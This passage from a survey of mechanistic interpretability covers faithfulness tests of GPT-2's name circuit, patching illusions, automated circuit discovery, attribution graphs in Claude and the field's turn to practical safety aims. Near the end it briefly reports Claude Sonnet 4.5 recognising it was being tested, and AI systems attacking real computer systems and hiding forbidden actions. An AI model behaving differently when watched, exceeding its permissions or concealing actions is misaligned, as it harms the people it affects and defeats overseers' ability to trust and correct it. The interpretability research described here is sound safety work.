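The 87% reflects several choices the team could reasonably have made differently. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used exactly the same ablation method. They then re-tested the GPT-2 circuit, changing one choice at a time.

| Change | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
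|---|---|
| Removing individual connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Substituting activations from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablating at every position in the sentence | Lower |
| Averaging over more reference sentences | Higher |
| Using sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |

The first row matters most. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as heads joined by particular connections, but their faithfulness test kept each head with all its connections. When Miller and colleagues kept only the described connections, at the specified positions, the median score was well above 100%. This means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the whole model does, so the explanation leaves out something that works against that name, and the score is no better than 87%.

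The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across sentences before the circuit is compared with the full model, or the two are compared on each sentence and the results averaged. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 5 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Both average 3, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Comparing first gives 80% on one sentence and 200% on the other, for an average of 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which lets overshooting on some sentences make up for undershooting on others. Miller and colleagues found that this happens often. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, as can happen when the full model's difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches GPT-2's behaviour on average but not on many individual sentences.

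Some of the sensitivity arises because the tests measure different things, rather than from error. Replacing outputs with zero removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit must supply it to pass. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names.

Miller and colleagues showed that whether a connection belongs to the "true" circuit depends on how it is ablated. They studied a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler had produced from a known program. One connection carried only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changed nothing, but replacing it with zero broke the program. When the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, three automated methods recovered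 it perfectly.

### Formal hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a perfect circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the sentences and lose on the other half.
- **Independence:** after someone removes the circuit, the remaining network's scores should have no relation to the full model's.
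- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one added at random.

Two circuits that people had built into small transformers passed all three tests, but the GPT-2 name circuit failed them all. An induction circuit from a small model passed the independence and minimality tests.

These standards are strict. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit and the model each score higher but ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scored 3.55 whenever the model scored 3.56 would fail. Shi and colleagues therefore added easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The name circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so its success isn't due to chance. They could also remove about 20% of its connections with little effect on faithfulness, which means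 the published circuit contains some unnecessary parts. The completeness test suggests that it is also missing some parts it needs.

In the easier tests, when the researchers substituted activations from sentences with other names, removing the circuit unexpectedly did more damage than removing every connection in the model. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality, especially with this kind of substitution.

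### Can patching create the thing it finds?

Patching a whole head is crude if the head carries several kinds of information. Researchers can instead patch a single direction v in the activations and leave the rest alone. If a and b are a component's activations for two sentences, patching from a into b gives

b′ = b + (v·a − v·b)v

Makelov and colleagues showed that this can mislead. Consider two neurons in an MLP. The activity of the first depends on which name comes first, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second could change the prediction, but it is always 0 on these sentences. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0), and patch along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71). Then v·a is 0.71, v·b is −0.71, and

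b′ = (−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)

The second neuron was inactive for both sentences, as it normally is, but the patch activates it using information from a neuron that has no effect. This changes the prediction, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model stores the order of the names along v.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small. An automated search produced a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, even though the layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They used the earlier circuit analysis to find another direction that does represent position, and checked its role with further experiments. They recommend such checks for any direction that a search produces, and argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the problem than those inside MLPs.

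Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the search method, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They reject the word "illusion" and think these cases show how networks spread information over many neurons. They also criticise Makelov and colleagues' test, which keeps only the part of a direction that later weights can read and checks whether patching that part still works.

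Their counterexample is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden neurons hold x, 0 and x, and the output multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so only the third neuron carries x to the output. Patching that neuron's value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 correctly gives 5. Patching only the part of that direction that the output can read gives 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject the third neuron.

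This result depends on whether the test rescales the readable part to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does. They expect rescaling to make the discrepancy worse, but in their example it removes the discrepancy and the output is 5 again. Rescaling also gives an output of 5 for a misleading direction that mixes the first two neurons, so in this tiny network the rescaled test can't distinguish a correct direction from a misleading one either.

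Their other objection is that the evidence is weak. In the MLP layers, patching the directions switched the model's answer to the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time in this setting. Wu and colleagues take this as a failure to find anything, whereas Makelov and colleagues had relied on how far the logit difference moved. Neither side disputes that a patch can work through a normally dormant neuron, so a successful patch along a learned direction doesn't by itself show that the model uses that direction.

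### Do automated methods find the same heads?

Tracing the circuit by hand took a great deal of work, so researchers have developed algorithms to do it. ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and others introduced in 2023, starts with the whole network and removes one connection at a time, keeping only those whose removal changes the result by more than a set tolerance. Attribution patching is much faster. It estimates the effect of patching a connection as

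effect ≈ (x − x′) · g

where x and x′ are the activations for the two sentences and g, the gradient, states how much a small change in each would affect the score. One pass forwards and backwards through the network gives estimates for every connection, but they can be wrong when a large change has a different effect from many small ones.

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six algorithms on GPT-2 small and compared each one's 15 top-ranked components with 15 heads from the original circuit. EAP and its two variants are forms of attribution patching. The patching score is computed by replacing activations outside the circuit with those from another sentence, and the ablation score by replacing them with zero. A score of 1 means full recovery.

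| Algorithm | Original heads found | Patching score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Attribution patching recovered most of the heads that people had found by hand. ACDC did badly partly because the comparison forced its results into a circuit of fixed size. The scores for EAP-GP support the finding by Miller and colleagues that the same circuit can look perfect or poor depending on the ablation.

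CD-T scored well on both tests, yet none of its top 15 components was one of the original heads. Twelve were MLPs, which Wang and colleagues had left out of their analysis. CD-T may therefore have found a part of the computation that they took for granted, rather than an alternative to the original circuit. The faithfulness scores also seem to be for a circuit larger than those 15 components, so the original heads could still be in it.

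Several circuits can therefore reproduce this behaviour about equally well, including the 26-head circuit, the 13-head version and the one with a fifth of its connections removed. The two smaller circuits are parts of the largest, and all three describe the same algorithm with different heads and connections included. If they had described truly different algorithms, comparing their faithfulness would not have shown which was right, so evidence about what each head does is very important.

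### Evidence that doesn't depend on ablation

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, looked for the circuit in GPT-2's weights alone. Each head writes to 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions and reads from another 64. The researchers measured how far one head's output directions overlap with a later head's input directions:

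overlap = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

The angles θ compare the two sets of directions, starting with the closest pair. The overlap is 0 if the later head can't read anything the earlier one writes, and 64 if the two sets are identical.

The links from one S-inhibition head to a name mover and two backup name movers had some of the highest scores for queries. Wang and colleagues had found this connection by path patching. The composition measure from Elhage and colleagues showed the circuit's heads less clearly. The new measure uses no sentences, so its agreement with the circuit can't be a side effect of the 15 templates or the choice of ablation, but the measure also can't show how strongly the model uses a connection on a given sentence. Yamagiwa and colleagues also re-measured which heads attend to duplicates and replaced one of the three duplicate-token heads with another. Wang and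 colleagues had already called that head's attention "fuzzy".

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested the classes by swapping weights between heads. If two heads do the same job, giving one the other's QK or OV circuit should barely change the model's predictions. Swapping one name mover with the others changed the predictions less than swapping it with heads from other classes. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping matches these results, the original classes scored 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28. The classes therefore reflect real differences between heads, though heads within a class are far from interchangeable.

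### Other sentences and other models

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a weakness. Because the circuit detects the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They tested passages with an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the introduction of the two names and John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. Their account also doesn't fully explain what happens in these passages, where the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second mention of Mary.

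The evidence from other models is thinner. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but some did not attend to the names. Curt Tigges and others described a circuit of 14 heads in seven groups for the same task in Pythia-160M. Haklay and colleagues checked one of these heads, supposedly a previous-token head, on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so a head with a clear role in the task's sentences can have a less consistent one elsewhere.

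Venkatesh (2026) compared two model families in *Architecture, Not Scale* by removing the most important heads one after another until the logit difference fell by 80%.

| Model | Logit difference before ablation | Ablations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 1 |

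In Pythia models, each attention head has its own keys and values, while in Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share them. Venkatesh argues that sharing concentrates circuits in fewer places and could make large models easier to study, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and methods.

The counts also aren't directly comparable, because one ablation in Qwen2.5 can disrupt a whole group of heads. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head is in the first layer, and removing that layer's attention also destroys the models' recall of facts. This looks more like a component that many tasks need than a circuit for names. The models barely preferred the correct name to begin with. In Pythia-160M it was only about 1.3 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 35 times in the original study of GPT-2 small.

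### A circuit that AI models know by heart

The GPT-2 circuit has also become a test for AI systems that do interpretability research. Haklay and colleagues built such a system from Claude Opus 4.1. It received a list of heads, ran its own experiments on them and proposed what each one does. On six published circuits, its explanations often agreed with those of human researchers.

But when the team asked Claude about this circuit, it listed the heads by number and gave their functions. It correctly identified all the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous-token heads, but wrongly added two heads to the duplicate-token class. During the experiments, it had never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original terms. GPT-5, which judged the answers, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit.

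To test whether Claude was relying on memory, the team mixed scrambled results into those from its experiments. Claude's accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, and then it fell sharply. Claude therefore used the experiments, since scrambling them would not have affected answers drawn only from memory. Its good performance with moderately scrambled results could come from memory or from working out the answer despite the noise. Either way, Claude finding this circuit again is now weak evidence that an AI system could analyse an unfamiliar one.

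### What is confirmed and what is not

The main types of head and their roles have held up under re-testing. Path patching, analysis of the weights, and swapping weights between heads all support the name movers as a class or their link to the S-inhibition heads. Searches using attribution patching also find most of the original heads. These methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any single faithfulness score.

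The circuit's exact boundaries have not been established. Researchers disagree about at least one duplicate-token head, a fifth of the connections seem unnecessary, and whether the backup heads belong depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. The account is also incomplete. The original team itself found sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the model very differently, and nobody has yet explained the MLPs' role in comparable detail.

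## Do circuits found in small networks help us understand large ones?

GPT-2 small, with about 117 million parameters, is larger than most of the networks that researchers have explained in comparable detail. The early researchers hoped that their methods, such as activation patching, and their findings, such as induction heads, would carry over to much larger models. Either can carry over without the other. For example, a method may work well on a large model and show it doing something that no small model does.

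### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) was an early direct test. It examined how the language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions by giving the letter A, B, C or D. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from school biology to accounting. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small, and 80 layers with 64 attention heads each.

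To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to produce the letter beside the right answer, and the smaller versions of Chinchilla couldn't do this. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when judged by the letter it chose, barely above guessing, and 32% when judged by the text of the answer. The full model scored 68% and 65%. The smaller versions did no better than chance even when a question only asked which option matched a given word, so researchers could not have found the circuit for choosing the letter by studying them.

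The team looked for the components that choose the letter and did not study how Chinchilla knows the answer. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate each component's direct effect on the logits of the four letters, then subtract the average of the four. If a head adds 2 to the logit of B and 0.4 to each of the others, the average is 0.8 and the head's net effect on B is 1.2. Of 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 supplied 80% of the total positive effect. When the team copied the activations of those 45 from one question into a run on another, the model recovered most of its normal accuracy on the first question's answer.

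The most interesting heads were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. Other heads, called content gatherers, move information from the text of the right answer, and the correct letter heads use it in their queries. In the GPT-2 name circuit, the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries in much the same way. So a pattern from a small model seems to recur in a larger one, though the study was not designed to test this.

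### Why the meaning stayed unclear

Lieberum and colleagues also wanted to know what information the correct letter heads use. They guessed that the queries and keys represent a position in a list, such as "second item", which would work for any set of labels. After subtracting the averages, they could reduce each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without harming its performance on ordinary questions. In the head they examined most closely, the keys for the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query for each answer pointed towards the matching corner. (Four points never need more than three dimensions once their average is removed, so the number three is not itself evidence for a list feature.)

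They tested the guess by changing the prompts.

| Change to the prompt | How well the three-dimensional version worked |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | About as well as before |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P | Recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 as labels | The heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla itself did badly |

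With unfamiliar labels, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the usual directions, but they were shorter, which makes attention less concentrated on the right letter. In an invented example, the directions for four letters point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so the dot product of unit vectors along any two of them is −⅓. If the query has length 3 and the keys have length 2, the right letter scores 6 and each wrong one −2, so the right letter gets 99.9% of the attention. Halving all the lengths changes the scores to 1.5 and −0.5 and reduces that share to 71%.

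The feature therefore seems to be partly general to list position and partly specific to A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues summarised the heads in a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that its variable names were only approximately right and that these inaccuracies would probably matter for unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D. They also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Their methods worked on a model of this size, but they described the results as "relatively noisy and at times contradictory".

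Differences between model families may be an obstacle, as well as differences in size. Venkatesh removed heads from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models until their accuracy at recalling facts fell by 80%. On facts that all the models in a family knew, this took 135, 50 and 93 heads in the three Pythia models, from smallest to largest, and one head in each Qwen2.5 model. The cautions about Venkatesh's results on the name task apply here too.

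### Replacing the MLPs with readable features

Whole heads and MLPs are coarse units, because each does many unrelated jobs. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that traces connections between much smaller ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate a model's MLPs. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

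a_ℓ = f(W_ℓ x_ℓ)
ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the output of its MLP. Each matrix D holds the directions that one layer's features write to layer ℓ. The function f sets any value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded very easy ones. To study a particular prompt more exactly, researchers add error terms to supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and hold every attention pattern at its original values. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two compute the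 output in the same way.

An attribution graph shows how the features affect one another on that prompt. The strength of a connection is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two features, and a feature's total input is the sum of its connections. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 adds 2 to a "say Austin" feature, a "say a capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4 adds 1.2, and an error term adds 0.3, for a total of 3.5. If the threshold is 2, "say Austin" fires, but it would not fire without "Texas" because the total would be 1.5.

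Real graphs are far larger. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour, but it often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using 30 million features. In one case, the model correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

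The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin", but Dallas also had direct connections to "Austin". To test the longer route in Claude itself, the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found in a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, because a purely memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce California's capital.

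The experiment matters because a graph can reach the right answer through steps the model didn't take. Since a feature can write to many later layers, a chain from A through B to C can appear in the replacement model as A acting on B and C separately. Lindsey and colleagues also note that some effects of their interventions agree with the graph automatically, because the procedure fixes the earlier layers. They consider changes in the model's output the best check.

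The team estimated that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the team says even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Other groups have since re-implemented the method for small open models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

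### What carried over, and what was lost

Some findings from small models have counterparts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues often found features late in the network that activate just before a likely word and make it less likely, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence but are uncertain about their exact role.

Studies of modular addition in small networks have been less helpful for understanding how a large model adds. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimates the rough size of the sum along one path and works out the last digit along another, then combines the two to get 95. Finding the last digit is addition modulo 10, which the small networks did with a trigonometric method. In Claude, the graph instead shows features that act as a lookup table, including one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. The same feature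 is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the model predicts the year by adding a journal's volume number to the year before its founding. When the team replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Claude reuses one piece of arithmetic in very different texts, but nobody could have predicted its form from the small networks.

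Attribution graphs keep the early idea of features joined by weighted connections, and researchers still check their explanations by intervening on the network. But each graph describes a single prompt, whereas a curve detector's weights describe its response to any image. Ameisen and colleagues could also identify connections that hold across prompts, but these were often harder to interpret because of interference between features.

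The graphs also leave out why attention heads attend where they do, since the method fixes the attention patterns in advance. In an induction head, choosing where to attend is the most important step. A graph could show that the head copied B, but not how the previous-token head led it to B. Lindsey and colleagues ran into the same problem when Claude had to give the opposite of "small". An important interaction between the features for "opposite" and "large" seemed to work by changing attention, and they call it a kind of counterexample to their own method.

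### Training a model to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and others at OpenAI trained new transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Barez and colleagues class this kind of training as interpretability by design.

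For each of several simple tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its loss on the task low. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary models with similar overall loss. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this had 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP produces one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

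This is close to the goal of *Zoom In*, a complete mechanism that a person can follow from weight to weight. It also includes the reason the head attends to the opening mark, which an attribution graph would omit. However, it doesn't explain the models that people use. Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Larger models did offer a better balance between ability and interpretability. The team also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one and described the results as preliminary.

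### The argument that the whole aim is mistaken

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more general objection in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" (2025). They argue that large networks are complex systems, like weather or organisms, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a short account of their parts. An explanation a person can understand has to be far smaller than the model, and they see no reason to expect that a model can be compressed that much without losing what matters. They also point out that years of effort have produced few practical results, and recommend working from the top down, by finding and controlling the representations of broad concepts such as honesty.

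In the Chinchilla study, the model's weights fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a few lines of pseudocode failed to describe even one class of heads once the labels changed. Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that the mechanisms of the model they studied can apparently be described faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

The objection is strongest against the aim of understanding a whole model and weaker against partial explanations. Researchers can learn that Claude used the concept of Texas to reach the answer "Austin" without understanding the rest of the model. Lindsey and colleagues also argue that top-down methods depend on someone first guessing what to look for. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, they expected it to choose the final word on reaching it, but they found features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before the second line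 began. In a test on 25 other poems, activating the features for a different word at that point made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The team admits that it didn't record its expectations in advance, so its claim to have been surprised rests on memory.

Cammarata disputes the premise that large networks are hard to read. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found the car circuit that suggested the idea of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because the circuit feeds into dog neurons and no later neuron recovers the car from them. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

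Much of the remaining mixture seems to Cammarata to have grown from a single origin. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how far down the range of activations one looks. They also cover only what neurons mean, and a model full of understandable neurons could still combine them in circuits too large for anyone to follow. Tigges and colleagues have begun to study those combinations by grouping the small circuits around each neuron according to what they do.

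### The turn to practical aims

Some of the people who built the field have lowered its aims. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. Nanda had led the modular-addition study, and he and János Kramár had worked on the Chinchilla study. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, favours those where interpretability has an advantage over other methods, and measures its progress by experiment.

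In a talk on the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model could recognise that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested and checked whether it behaved worse. They needed a direction in the activations to do this, but they didn't need to understand the circuit that produces it.

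The practical approach gives up the prospect of finding a dangerous mechanism that no test has triggered, which was part of what made reverse-engineering attractive for safety. But the ambitious methods can't yet provide this either. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model's attribution graphs would be only modest evidence that the model is safe, since the graphs could easily miss one.

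Anthropic has since changed course as well. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main focus had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was representing internally when it did so.

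Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 describes an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original lens measures how small changes at a middle layer affect what comes later, and averages this over many positions in text. The new one groups similar activations, calculates a separate average for each group, and largely discounts groups that produce poor readings. It can reveal an intermediate step such as "Texas" without researchers having to trace the weights that produced it.

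Other companies are still interested in studying the networks' own parts. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Anthropic is still pursuing the original project, and it still uses very small models for the hardest questions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the aim of reading a network as one reads a computer program, with explanations that hold in every context. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the calculated connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the features they linked were never active together. These connections may be interference weights, but the team could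 not show which ones were in a model that large. They therefore trained a one-layer transformer, where they could score each connection by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps.
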